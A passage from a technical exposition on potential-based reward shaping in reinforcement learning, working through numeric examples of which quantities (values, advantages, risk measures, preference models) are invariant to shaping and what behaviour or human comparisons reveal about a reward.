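Two reward functions that agree about every choice in the original problem can disagree when we add a new state. Suppose we add a state E with two actions, one leading to B and one to C, and set the reward for both steps to zero. Under the original rewards the agent goes to B, since 0.5 × 4 is more than 0.5 × 0. Under the shifted rewards it goes to C, since 0.5 × 8 is more than 0.5 × 4. If we had added E to the original problem first and then applied the shifted form's potential, the step from E to C would have had a reward of −4, and the agent would have gone to B in both versions. Setting both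 rewards to zero is therefore an extra assumption, and its meaning depends on the potential. We would have to observe what the agent does at E to know which action it prefers there.

Whether the agent's prospects improve over time also depends on the potential. As the agent goes from A to C, the best value available to it falls from 2 to 0 under the original rewards but rises from 2 to 8 in the shifted form. The step is a mistake in every form, because its advantage is always −1.

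### Value differences under a constant potential

*Relative Value Learning* appears to contradict this, because it argues that the absolute scale of values does not affect behaviour and that only differences in value between states matter. It builds a learning method on those differences. The argument is correct when the potential is the same in every state, but not for potentials in general.

The method trains a neural network to take two states and output the difference in their values under the current policy. The network's design guarantees that swapping the states reverses the sign. The target for training comes from subtracting one Bellman equation from another:

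V(s₁) − V(s₂) = r(s₁) − r(s₂) + γ × the expected difference in value between their next states,

where r(s) is the expected reward for the policy's next step from s. The paper proves that repeatedly applying this equation converges to the true differences. In the four-state example, the network would therefore learn 4, 0 or −4 for the pair B and C, depending on which form of the reward it trained on. It removes one number from the description, the common offset, and leaves the rest of the potential in place.

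In tasks that end, adding (1 − γ)c to every reward raises all values by c only if an absorbing state such as D keeps giving a reward of (1 − γ)c forever. If the added reward stops when the task ends, it favours long runs when c is positive and short runs when c is negative. Setting the value of terminal states to zero also determines absolute values, because the difference in value between a state and a terminal state is then the value of that state. The method has to rewrite its training targets for transitions that end a game, because the network does not output absolute values there.

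To produce advantages, the method sets the value of the first state in each stretch of play to zero and measures the other values relative to it. This is a form of gauge fixing, but it shifts the values without shifting the rewards. If C₀ is the true value of the first state, every temporal-difference error rises by (1 − γ)C₀. In the example, C₀ = V(A) = 2, so the errors for left and right become 1 and 0 instead of 0 and −1, and right is still worse by 1. The added amount is the same for every action, so it does not change the average policy update, but it makes individual updates noisier by adding a variance term that grows as the square of C₀. The paper reduces this noise by estimating the relative values of the starting states of different stretches.

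In tests on 49 Atari games, with ten runs per game, the method scored higher on average than the standard algorithm PPO in 30 games. It beat Direct Advantage Estimation, which learns advantages without learning values first, in 37. Advantages stay the same under shaping with any potential, while value differences stay the same only if the potential is constant. The results therefore suggest that the more invariant quantity is not necessarily easier to learn from.

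### Risk and the spread of returns

An agent's objective may depend on how much its returns vary as well as on their average. For a fixed starting state, shaping subtracts the same number from every possible return. This shifts the distribution of returns without changing its shape, so the variance and the gap between the best and worst returns stay the same.

The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average return in the worst fraction of cases, such as the worst 5 per cent. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, study policies that maximise the CVaR of the whole return from a fixed starting state, s₀. Shaping lowers every policy's CVaR by Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies by CVaR also stays the same.

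The best policy for CVaR generally depends on the past, since an agent that has already done badly may need to act differently from one that has done well. A standard solution, which Muni and colleagues trace to Bäuerle and Ott, adds a running budget z to the state and updates it after each step to (z + reward)/γ. The budget is gauge-dependent because it records the return of only a fragment of the trajectory. Starting from z = 0 at A, going right gives a budget of 2 at C under the original rewards and −6 under the shifted ones. The return still to come from C is 0 and 8 respectively, so the budget plus the future return is 2 in both cases. In general, if the starting budget rises by Φ(s₀), the budget in each later state s rises by Φ(s), which cancels the fall in the remaining return. The agent can therefore make the same decisions, but any measure of how well it has done so far depends on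 the potential.

Another approach, nested risk, applies the risk measure at every step to the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Nested risk is also safe under shaping if adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the measure, as with CVaR. The γΦ(s') terms cancel inside the measure, and Φ(s) comes out as a constant.

Shaping can, however, change how policies rank when risk is measured on single rewards. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) describes a formulation that measures risk by the lower tail of the reward at a random time step, with early steps given more weight. With no risk aversion, this ranks policies by expected return, so shaping doesn't change the ranking. At the most cautious extreme, it ranks them by the smallest reward that can occur. In the shifted form, the smallest reward is 0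 for going left and −3 for going right, so left is safer. If Φ(B) = −8 and every other potential is zero, the rewards for going left become −4 and 12, those for going right go back to 1 and 0, and right is safer. Both versions give left a return of 2 and right a return of 1.

Shaping can also change which choice is optimal when the agent maximises a nonlinear utility of the return, even from a fixed start. Buffet, Pietquin and Weng (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe transforming the cumulated reward as the usual way to build in an attitude to risk. Suppose an agent maximises the expected square root of its return and can have either a certain return of 4 or an even chance of 0 or 9. It takes the certain 4, because √4 = 2 and the gamble averages 1.5. A potential of −16 at the starting state adds 16 to every return. The certain option is then worth √20, about 4.47, and the gamble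 is worth (√16 + √25)/2 = 4.5, so the agent gambles. An exponential utility of the return G, −exp(−kG) with k > 0, avoids this because adding a constant to G multiplies every utility by the same positive number. Buffet and colleagues also mention a method by Mihatsch and Neuneier that transforms the temporal-difference errors instead of the return. Those errors stay the same under shaping when the values shift too, so the resulting attitude to risk does not depend on the potential.

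Random starting states cause a further problem. Suppose that the four-state example begins in A or B with equal probability. The return from B does not depend on the policy, because B has only one action. Compare the original rewards with those shaped by Φ(B) = 4 and every other potential zero:

| Reward function | Left: returns from A, B | Left: mean, variance | Right: returns from A, B | Right: mean, variance |
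|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 4 | 3, 1 | 1, 4 | 2.5, 2.25 |
| Shaped with Φ(B) = 4 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.25 |

The mean for left is higher by 0.5 in both rows, as it must be. Left also has the lower variance under the original rewards, but right does after shaping. Subtracting the variance from the mean gives 2 for left and 0.25 for right in the first row, and 0 for left and 0.25 for right in the second. An agent that maximizes this difference should therefore go left under the original rewards and right under the shaped ones.

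The reason is that the total variance has two parts. One is the average variance of returns from a given start, which shaping does not change. The other is the variance of V(s₀) across starting states, which depends on how much better it is to start in one state than another. Shaping changes those differences, and the effect on the variance depends on the policy. Shaping can also change how CVaR compares policies. Under the original rewards, the worst half of runs have a return of 2 for left and 1 for right, but after shaping the worst half are the runs from B, with a return of 0 for both policies.

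The problem disappears if the potential has the same value in every possible starting state, since all returns then shift by the same amount. Skalse and colleagues call such a potential k-initial, where k is the shared value. Computing the variance separately for each starting state and averaging the results gives a measure of risk that doesn't depend on the potential.

### Testing a new quantity

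We can test a quantity that is not in the table by writing it in terms of rewards, replacing each R(s,a,s') with R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s), and checking whether Φ cancels. For two routes of n and m steps with the same start and end, shaping changes the difference in return by (γⁿ − γᵐ)Φ(end). If the routes have different lengths, this change is zero only when Φ(end) = 0 or γ = 1. To compare such routes properly, we have to include the rewards that come after they meet.

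An often quicker test is whether someone who knew the environment and the advantages, but not the rewards, could compute the quantity. If so, the quantity is invariant, because shaping doesn't change the advantages. Regret passes this test. An action's advantage under the best policy is minus the expected loss from taking that action once, so an agent's regret is the expected discounted sum of these losses along its path. In the advantage form, a policy's expected return is minus its regret, for instance −0.5 for the coin toss at A. The values V(B) and V(C) fail the test, because B and C each have only one action, whose advantage is 0 whatever the rewards are.

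A quantity can fail the advantage test without being gauge-dependent. Suppose a state has one action, which leads with equal probability to one of two terminal states. The reward could be 0 in both cases, or 1 in one and −1 in the other. The action's advantage is 0 under either reward function, but the variance of the return is 0 under the first and 1 under the second. No potential turns one reward function into the other, because both outcomes start from the same state and terminal states have zero potential. The variance passes the substitution test even though it cannot be computed from the advantages, which average over next states.

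## Is shaping the only freedom left in a reward inferred from behaviour?

Behaviour leaves more of the reward undetermined than the choice of potential. As the last example showed, no potential turns rewards of 0 for two equally likely endings into rewards of 1 and −1. But an agent that maximises its expected return makes the same choices under both pairs of rewards, because each pair averages 0.

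### Sorting rewards by the data they produce

Skalse and colleagues give a general method for determining how ambiguous a reward is and whether the ambiguity matters. They treat each data source as a function that maps a reward function to the data an observer would collect, in unlimited quantity, if that reward were the true one. Two reward functions belong to the same class if they produce the same data. An observer can learn at most which class contains the true reward.

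Each use of a reward also divides reward functions into classes whose members give the same answer in that use. If we only want the best policy, two reward functions with the same best policies are interchangeable. A source of data is sufficient for a use when any two rewards that produce the same data also give the same answer in that use. In the four-state example, knowing that left is the best action at A is enough to compute the best policy, but not the regret of choosing by coin toss, which depends on how much better left is.

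Ambiguity also carries over from one quantity to anything computed from it. For example, two reward functions with the same Q-values agree on everything we can compute from those Q-values.

### Changes other than shaping

Besides shaping, four kinds of change matter for describing these classes.

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Doubling the original rewards makes left worth 4 and right worth 2, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

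Next-state redistribution changes the rewards for the different outcomes of an action but keeps their average. It needs some randomness, so suppose the agent can slip. When it goes right at A, it reaches C with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and receives a reward of 1 either way. Rewards of 0 for reaching C and 10 for slipping to B have the same average, 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1. The Q-value of right is therefore 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 4 = 1.2 under both reward functions. Redistribution also allows any reward for a transition with probability zero, such as going left and arriving at C, because that reward doesn't affect the average.

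Changing the rewards on unreachable transitions affects only steps that the agent can never take. For example, the extra state E has one action leading to B and another to C. If the agent never starts in E and no action leads there, an observer who sees only the agent's runs learns nothing about its choice at E, so the rewards there can be anything. An observer who had the whole policy, including the choice at E, would know more about those rewards.

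An optimality-preserving transformation is any change that leaves the same actions optimal in every state. To construct one, choose any number Ψ(s) for each state. Then choose rewards for which the average of

R(s,a,s') + γΨ(s')

equals Ψ(s) for every action that was optimal before, and is less than Ψ(s) for every other action. By the Bellman equation, Ψ(s) is then the value of s under the best policy for the new rewards, and the same actions are best. It makes no difference how far the other actions fall short. In the example without slipping, the reward for the step from A to C can be 1.9 or −1,000, and left is still best. Shaping, positive scaling and redistribution are all special cases.

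### What each kind of behaviour determines

Nobody observes Q-values directly, but they are a useful place to start because policies come from them. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives

average of R(s,a,s') = Q(s,a) − γ × average of V(s').

For a known policy and environment, the Q-values therefore determine only the average reward of each action in each state, which fixes the reward up to redistribution. Any policy computed from them leaves the reward at least as ambiguous.

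A Boltzmann-rational policy is like a soft-optimal one, but uses the optimal policy's ordinary Q-values instead of the entropy-regularised ones. The two policies generally differ, but Skalse and colleagues prove that they leave the same ambiguity about the reward. If the observer knows the environment, γ and β, either policy determines the reward up to redistribution and shaping.

For the Boltzmann-rational policy, the proof first recovers the advantages. The log ratio of two actions' probabilities, divided by β, is the difference between their Q-values. The best action has an advantage of 0, so these differences give all the other advantages. If two reward functions have the same advantages but different values, V and V', shaping the first with Φ = V − V' gives it the same values as the second, and therefore the same Q-values. Any remaining difference between the two rewards must be redistribution.

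Optimal behaviour determines much less about the reward. It fixes the reward only up to optimality-preserving transformations, and even this requires the agent to take every optimal action at least some of the time. Without that assumption, an action the agent never takes might be as good as the one it takes. A reward of zero everywhere would then explain any behaviour, as Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000.

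To compare these results, we can add a third action at A, "straight", which leads directly to D with a reward of 0. Without slipping, left is worth 2, right 1 and straight 0. There are now five rewards and three free potentials, so shaping leaves two independent numbers unchanged.

| What the observer knows | Changes that make no difference to it | What it fixes in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Q-values | Redistribution | All five rewards |
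| Soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational policy, with β known | Redistribution, shaping | Left beats right by 1 and straight by 2 |
| Ranking of all policies | Redistribution, shaping, positive scaling | Left beats straight by twice as much as it beats right |
| Optimal actions in every state | All optimality-preserving transformations | Left beats right and straight |

Each row determines the rows below it. A soft-optimal policy therefore determines the ranking of all policies in the environment where the observer saw it. An optimal policy usually does not, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves this by counting. With finitely many states and actions, there are only finitely many ways to choose which actions are optimal in each state. Except in the smallest problems, reward functions produce infinitely many rankings of policies, so many rankings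 must share the same optimal actions.

Watching an optimal agent's runs gives even less information than knowing its policy. An agent that always goes left never visits C, so if C had several actions, an observer could not tell which was best there. The observer would learn only that nothing available through C makes going right as good as going left.

### Why noisy behaviour reveals more

A soft-optimal agent reveals more than a perfect one because it makes large mistakes less often than small ones. With β = 1, it goes left about 67 per cent of the time, right 24 per cent and straight 9 per cent. The observer can work out the margins from these frequencies. For example, the logarithm of 67/24 is about 1, which is the margin of left over right. A perfect agent goes left every time and would still do so if straight were worth 1.9, so the observer can't even tell whether right is better than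 straight.

Noise that doesn't depend on the reward doesn't help to identify it. Suppose an agent takes the best action 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picks an action at random. Its mistakes are equally common whether they reduce the expected return by 0.1 or 1,000, so an observer learns only which action is best.

The observer also has to know β to learn the size of the margins. Doubling every reward and halving β gives the same soft-optimal policy, so an unknown β adds positive scaling to the ambiguity. This loss is mild because scaling preserves the ranking of policies, but other errors about how the agent chooses are more serious. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that inference based on the Boltzmann-rational model is guaranteed to recover the right ranking if the only error is a wrong β, but that this guarantee fails for any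 other error in the model. People's choices rarely fit the model exactly, so the table shows the best case for an observer.

### The same theorem in econometrics

Economists had already found the result for soft-optimal behaviour while studying dynamic discrete choice, which models linked decisions such as when to replace a bus engine. In these models, the person always takes the best action, but each action's payoff includes a random shock that the person sees and the economist does not. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, the economist sees the same exponential choice probabilities that a soft-optimal policy produces. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two models are equivalent when the shocks average zero and their scale matches β. Choices alone therefore cannot show whether an agent randomises deliberately or responds to shocks the observer cannot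 see.

Kang traces the identification theorem to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), and its version for entropy-regularised agents to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021). The theorem concerns rewards r(s,a) that depend on the state and action but not on the next state. Two such rewards, r and r', have the same soft-optimal policy exactly when some potential Φ satisfies

r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s),

where E is the average over next states.

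The earlier argument about soft Q-values shows that shaping preserves the policy. For the converse, let V(s) be the soft maximum of the Q-values in s, and let π(a|s) be the probability of action a. The definition of a soft-optimal policy gives

(1/β) log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] − V(s).

If r' has the same policy, the equation also holds with r' and its soft values V', and the left-hand side is unchanged. Setting the two right-hand sides equal and rearranging gives the formula in the theorem, with Φ = V − V'.

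Choosing Φ = V gives an especially simple reward, (1/β) log π(a|s). In the original two-action example with β = 1, this is −0.31 for left, −1.31 for right, and 0 for every other step. With these rewards, an agent that considered only its next reward would behave the same way as the original agent, which looks ahead to the reward of 4.

Cao and colleagues' theorem covers finite sets of states and actions, but a robot's joint angles and motor forces vary continuously. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) extend the theorem to very general spaces of states and actions, for tasks with a fixed number of steps. The potential may differ from step to step and must be zero after the last one. They prove that two rewards produce the same distribution of runs exactly when they differ only by shaping, except on a set of state-action pairs that has probability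 zero. Which sets have probability zero does not depend on the reward, because a soft-optimal policy never completely rules out an action. The central step of their proof is the same subtraction.

### Using a learned reward in another environment

Redistribution is harmless in the environment where the observer watched the agent, because expected returns depend only on average rewards, which it leaves unchanged there. It can change those averages in another environment.

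If the floor gets wetter, the agent that slipped to B on one in ten attempts to go right might now slip on two in ten. Under the original rewards, right is then worth 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 4 = 1.4, so left is still better at 2. Under the redistributed rewards of 0 for reaching C and 10 for slipping, the average reward for going right rises from 1 to 2, and right is worth 2.4, so right is now better. The two reward functions predict the same behaviour on the drier floor but make different actions optimal on the wetter one.

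We can make the new average anything we like. Let x be the reward for reaching C and y the reward for slipping to B. To fit the old data while giving going right an average reward of 100 on the wet floor, we need

0.9x + 0.1y = 1 and 0.8x + 0.2y = 100,

which gives x = −98 and y = 892. Skalse and colleagues' transfer theorem generalises this calculation. Wherever the probabilities of the next states differ between two environments, the corresponding pair of equations has a solution, because two different probability distributions cannot be multiples of each other. For each such state and action, some redistributed reward fits everything seen in the first environment and has any chosen average in the second.

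The theorem applies to any data computable from Q-values, including all the policies discussed here, even if the environments differ in only one state. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that, even in that case, rewards that fit the same behaviour can rank policies in almost opposite orders in the new environment.

This is a worst case, and smaller changes in the environment require more extreme rewards to produce it. On the wet floor, an average of 100 requires a gap of 990 between the rewards for slipping and not slipping. If the chance of slipping rose only from 0.10 to 0.11, the gap would have to be 9,900. An observer who can rule out such large rewards has some protection, but that protection comes from an assumption about the reward, not from the agent's behaviour.

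Shaping is less harmful than the other freedoms. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that two reward functions agree on every choice between probability distributions over trajectories from the same state exactly when they differ by shaping and positive scaling. Such rewards agree whatever the transition probabilities are. If the potential and the scale were the only unknowns, a learned reward would still rank policies correctly after any change in those probabilities, as long as the discount factor stayed the same.

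The transfer theorem requires rewards that depend on the next state. If each action in a state has a single reward r(s,a), no reward can be redistributed among next states, and Q-values determine the reward completely. But a reward inferred from a soft-optimal policy still isn't safe to transfer, because the shaping term for r(s,a) contains γE[Φ(s')], an average that uses the old transition probabilities.

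For example, suppose the chance of slipping is 0.1, Φ(B) = −20 and every other potential is zero. The reward becomes −10 for going left, 0 for going right, 24 for the step from B to D, and 0 for the step from C to D. Left is still worth −10 + 0.5 × 24 = 2, and right is still worth 0.5 × 0.1 × 24 = 1.2. If the chance of slipping rises to 0.2, right appears to be worth 2.4, more than left. This is wrong because the reward of 0 for going right is an average over its two outcomes, calculated with the old chance of slipping. With a separate reward for each outcome, 1 for reaching C and −9 for reaching B, the same potential would give right its correct value of 1.4.

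### Invariance under shaping is not enough

Every kind of behaviour discussed here leaves the potential open, so behaviour cannot support a conclusion that changes with the potential. Some conclusions that hold under every potential also have no support from behaviour. One example concerns the difference between the reward for slipping to B and the reward for going to B deliberately. Shaping never changes this difference, because both steps start at A and end at B. Yet the difference is 1 under the original rewards and 10 under the redistributed ones. It would be −8 if reaching C gave 2 and slipping gave −8, which again averages 1. However long we watch the agent on the drier floor, we cannot infer from its choices whether it likes or dislikes slipping.

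What we can infer from behaviour depends on how the agent chooses its actions. If the agent is soft-optimal, with a known β in a known environment, we can infer exactly what can be computed from the environment and the advantages. If the agent is optimal, we don't know even the sizes of the advantages, and can infer only what follows from knowing which actions are best.

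## Do preferences survive a change of potential?

An agent's behaviour does not determine the potential, because the agent only chooses between actions available in its current state. A person comparing recordings can also judge steps that start in different states. For example, we could ask whether the step from B to D is better than the step from C to D, a choice no agent ever faces. Whether we can infer the potential from the answers depends on which recordings we show and, for fragments, on how the person judges them.

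Skalse and colleagues work out what unlimited comparisons reveal if people make random mistakes of a particular kind. In their model, the chance of preferring one trajectory to another depends on the difference between their returns, G₁ and G₂:

P(1 over 2) = logistic(β(G₁ − G₂)), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The inverse temperature β > 0 sets how reliably the person picks the higher return. The examples below use β = 1.

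### Whole trajectories from one starting state

Shaping lowers the return of every trajectory from A by the same amount, Φ(A), so it doesn't change how they compare. Going left returns 1 more than going right in the original, advantage and shifted forms, so a person prefers left with probability logistic(1) = 0.73 in each. An observer who knows β can recover the difference of 1 from enough comparisons, but learns nothing from them about the potential of any state.

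As with a soft-optimal agent, the mistakes reveal the size of the difference. Someone who always picks the higher return reveals only the order. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where the order isn't enough to find the best action. A safe action always has a reward of 0, while a risky one has an equal chance of a loss of 10 or a win. The risky action is better on average if the win is worth 11, and the safe one is better if the win is worth 9. In both cases, a person who compares the outcomes ranks the win first, the safe outcome second and the loss last.

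### Lotteries over trajectories

Asking about lotteries solves this problem. A lottery is a probability distribution over trajectories, such as a coin toss between two of them. In the example with a third action at A, left, right and straight have returns of 2, 1 and 0. A person who cares only about expected return is indifferent between right for certain and a coin toss between left and straight. From this indifference, the observer learns that the return of right is exactly halfway between the other two, even though the person makes no mistakes.

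John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the standard theory of such choices in the 1940s. Their theorem requires preferences over lotteries to satisfy four axioms, one of which rules out preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. If the axioms hold, there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The preferences determine this function except for its unit and its zero, which are also what differ between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

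Skalse and colleagues apply the theorem with the return as the utility function. For trajectories from A, positive scaling changes the unit and shaping moves the zero by −Φ(A). The potentials of B and C don't affect the utility of any trajectory from A, because they only move reward between the first and second steps. A utility function for whole trajectories therefore has two free numbers, and the remaining freedom is in how we divide each trajectory's utility among its steps.

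The axioms do not guarantee that we can divide utility in this way. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) explain in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that the axioms allow utility to depend on the entire history, and that a further axiom is needed for a reward that depends only on the latest experience. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) find that memoryless preferences give a reward for each transition and a factor that multiplies the future return. Writing utility as the usual sum of rewards requires a stronger condition. Under a still stronger one, the utility of a goal-seeking agent is a difference in potential between states.

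### Trajectories from different starting states

Now suppose the agent can start in A or B. Under the original rewards, the trajectory from B has a return of 4 and going left from A has a return of 2, so a person prefers the trajectory from B with probability logistic(2) = 0.88. In the advantage form both returns are 0, so the probability is 0.50. We can therefore infer the difference between Φ(A) and Φ(B) from these comparisons, but not from behaviour, because the agent doesn't choose where it starts.

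Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited noisy comparisons of this kind determine the reward up to changes to unreachable transitions and shaping with a k-initial potential, which has the same value k at every starting state. If A is the only starting state, every potential is k-initial, so the comparisons rule out none. Each additional starting state fixes one more difference in potential. If the observer also sees the exact return of each trajectory, k must be zero, but the potentials of states where the agent never starts remain free.

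The same theorem holds for lotteries, except that multiplying the reward by a positive constant also leaves the preferences unchanged. Skalse and colleagues prove that these changes to the reward don't affect comparisons made without mistakes, but they leave open whether other changes also have no effect.

### Scoring a reward against human rankings

Starting states also matter when a designer wants to check a proposed reward function against a person's rankings. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It takes pairs of trajectories, or of lotteries over trajectories, and compares the person's preference in each pair with the order of their expected returns:

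score = (N₊ − N₋) / √((N₊ + N₋ + Tᵣ)(N₊ + N₋ + Tₕ)).

N₊ is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and N₋ is the number on which they disagree. Tᵣ is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Tₕ is the number that tie only in the person's ranking. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

In a driving example, a reward function gives returns of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A lottery with a 90 per cent chance of a safe trip and a 10 per cent chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked. A person would probably rather stay parked. If their preferences match the reward on the other five of the six pairs, the score is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

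Muslimani and colleagues prove that the score is the same for every potential if and only if the two sides of each pair have the same distribution of starting states. For an example where the starting states differ, suppose a person ranks the trajectory from B first, going left from A second and going right from A third. The original returns are 4, 2 and 1, so the score is 1. Shaping with Φ(B) = 4 and every other potential zero changes the first return to 0. The returns now order two of the three pairs differently from the person's ranking, and the score falls to −0.33, although the agent's best action and its margin are the same.

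The theorem also assumes that trajectories run to their end. A clip that stops after n steps keeps the term γⁿΦ(sₙ), so shaping can change how the scores of two clips compare even if both start in the same state.

In a study, the score helped 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners choose the better of two reward functions for a small grid world. They saw 12 trajectories ranked by the task's own performance measure, which stood in for an expert. They picked the reward function that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time without the score and 93 per cent of the time with it.

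A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), asked another 11 practitioners to tune eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time if the designer had seen the score and 20 per cent if not. Tuning was laborious even with the score, taking an average of 44 adjustments per person. The paper therefore replaces the count of agreements with a smooth function of the difference in returns, which a program can use to train a reward model directly. Since this function also depends only on differences within pairs, the same condition on starting states applies.

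### Two models of how people compare fragments

Short clips are easier to judge than whole trajectories, so many experiments ask people to compare fragments. To learn from the answers, a program needs a model of how people make these comparisons. The most common one, the partial-return model, assumes that people add up the rewards within each fragment σ:

P(σ₁ over σ₂) = logistic(G(σ₁) − G(σ₂)).

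Knox and colleagues proposed the regret model as an alternative. It assumes that people judge how far the actions in a fragment fall short of the best ones:

regret(σ) = Σ γᵗ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ,aₜ)] = −Σ γᵗ A*(sₜ,aₜ)

P(σ₁ over σ₂) = logistic(regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁)).

The stars mark quantities for the best policy. Knox and colleagues mostly work without discounting, which corresponds to γ = 1.

| Comparison | Model | Original | Advantage form | Shifted form |
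|---|---|---|---|---|
| B→D over C→D | Partial return | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| B→D over C→D | Regret | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A→B over A→C | Partial return | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| A→B over A→C | Regret | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| A→B→D over A→C→D | Either | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Shaping changes the partial return of a fragment by γⁿΦ(end) − Φ(start). The first row changes because the fragments start in different states, and the third because they end in different states. Under the original rewards, someone who judges fragments by partial return will usually prefer the step from A to C, even though it is a mistake. Regret is the same in every form because it is a sum of advantages, which shaping does not change.

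The regret rows match the advantage-form column of the partial-return rows. In the advantage form, each reward is an advantage, so the return of a fragment is minus its regret. The regret model is therefore the partial-return model with the potential set to Φ = V*.

### What fragment comparisons reveal

If people follow partial return, unlimited comparisons can determine the reward completely, so the potential is no longer free. Skalse and colleagues prove that the reward is determined for every transition that can occur, provided that the observer knows β and can compare fragments of any length. Comparing each transition with an empty fragment is enough. The empty fragment has a return of 0, so the log odds of preferring the transition are β times its reward.

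If people choose by regret, their preferences don't determine the potential. Comparisons of single steps reveal only the advantages, which an observer could also learn by watching a Boltzmann-rational agent. The reward is therefore determined only up to potential shaping and next-state redistribution.

The same answers therefore support different conclusions. Suppose people choose B→D over C→D half the time. Under the partial-return model, the two steps have equal rewards, which rules out the original and shifted forms. Under the regret model, we learn nothing about the reward, because B and C each have only one action, whose regret is always zero.

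Some data can count against the regret model. If people chose B→D 98 per cent of the time, they could not be following regret. But if the partial-return model may use any reward function, no comparisons can be evidence for regret over partial return. A person who follows partial return, with the advantage form as their reward, would give the same answers as a person who follows regret. To tell the two models apart, we need to know the person's rewards from some other source.

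Knox and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite conclusion about which model is more informative. They call a preference model identifiable if unlimited comparisons of fragments of a fixed length reveal which policies are optimal, a weaker requirement than determining the reward. The regret model always meets it, with or without mistakes. The partial-return model can fail in three ways:

- People who make no mistakes reveal only the order of outcomes, as in the example of the risky action.
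- Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change any comparison between fragments of equal length, but it can change whether an agent should finish a task or prolong it.
- Single-step fragments reveal nothing about the discount factor.

Skalse and colleagues avoid these problems by assuming noisy answers, fragments of different lengths and a known discount factor. Partial-return comparisons reveal more about the reward when all three assumptions hold, but otherwise they can fail to identify the best policy.

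### Judging a fragment by what might come next

The regret model assumes that people know the best policy, which is often unrealistic. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) illustrate the problem with a robot looking for treasure on a grid. Suppose someone wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, near the treasure. They will prefer a fragment in which it moves left. A program built with the correct map of the grid, and on the assumption that the person knows the grid doesn't wrap around, will infer that they attach a large reward to the left edge.

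Marklund and Van Roy instead assume that people add their own estimate of the future to the partial return. With discounting, the score of a fragment of n steps is

G(σ) + γⁿV(sₙ),

where V is the person's estimate and may be wrong. The program learns the reward and V together, so it can attribute the preference for moving left to a mistaken belief. They prove that, under two axioms, any reward function that fits the comparisons in this way also ranks lotteries over infinite trajectories correctly.

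If we shape the reward and lower V by Φ, the terms at the end of the fragment cancel and the score changes by −Φ(start). The potential therefore doesn't affect preferences between fragments that start in the same state. The probability of preferring A→B to A→C is 0.73 in all three forms. The probability of preferring B→D to C→D still varies, because these fragments start in different states. It is 0.98, 0.50 and 0.02 in the three forms, the same as with partial return, because D has a value of 0.

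*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026), a more recent proposal, behaves the same way. It assumes that people extrapolate from the policy they are watching, so its preference model adds that policy's Q-value for the last action in each fragment. The method compares fragments from different starting states, so under this model people's answers depend on the potentials of those states.

### Which model fits people better

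Knox and colleagues tested the partial-return and regret models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants learned to steer a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid, where reaching the destination earned 50 dollars and hitting a sheep cost 50. Each move cost 1 or 2 dollars depending on the road surface, coins added a dollar, and roadblocks subtracted one. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of fragments. Excluding people who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

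Teaching participants the rewards made it possible to distinguish the two models. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, participants tended to prefer the fragment in which the van's position improved more, as measured by the change in state value. Partial return alone cannot explain this tendency, which had a rank correlation of at least 0.3 in both groups of pairs large enough to test.

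The regret model also predicted participants' answers better. Its average loss on held-out data was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the partial-return model and 0.69 for guessing. At these losses, the regret model typically gave the participant's actual answer a probability of about 0.57, and the partial-return model about 0.54. The difference supports the regret model, but both models leave most of the variation in people's answers unexplained.

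Knox and colleagues then learned rewards from the preferences and trained agents on those rewards. With about 18 to 91 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the partial-return model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal behaviour. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to improve the partial-return model's results, and without that batch the model did worse than an agent acting at random.

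These results give researchers a reason to avoid comparing fragments. The experiments in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compare whole trajectories because partial return does not match how people judge fragments. Comparing whole trajectories makes it harder for a program to work out which steps made a trajectory good. The two models agree on whole trajectories that start in the same state if transitions are deterministic, but such comparisons do not determine the potential under either model.

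### Mistaking advantages for rewards

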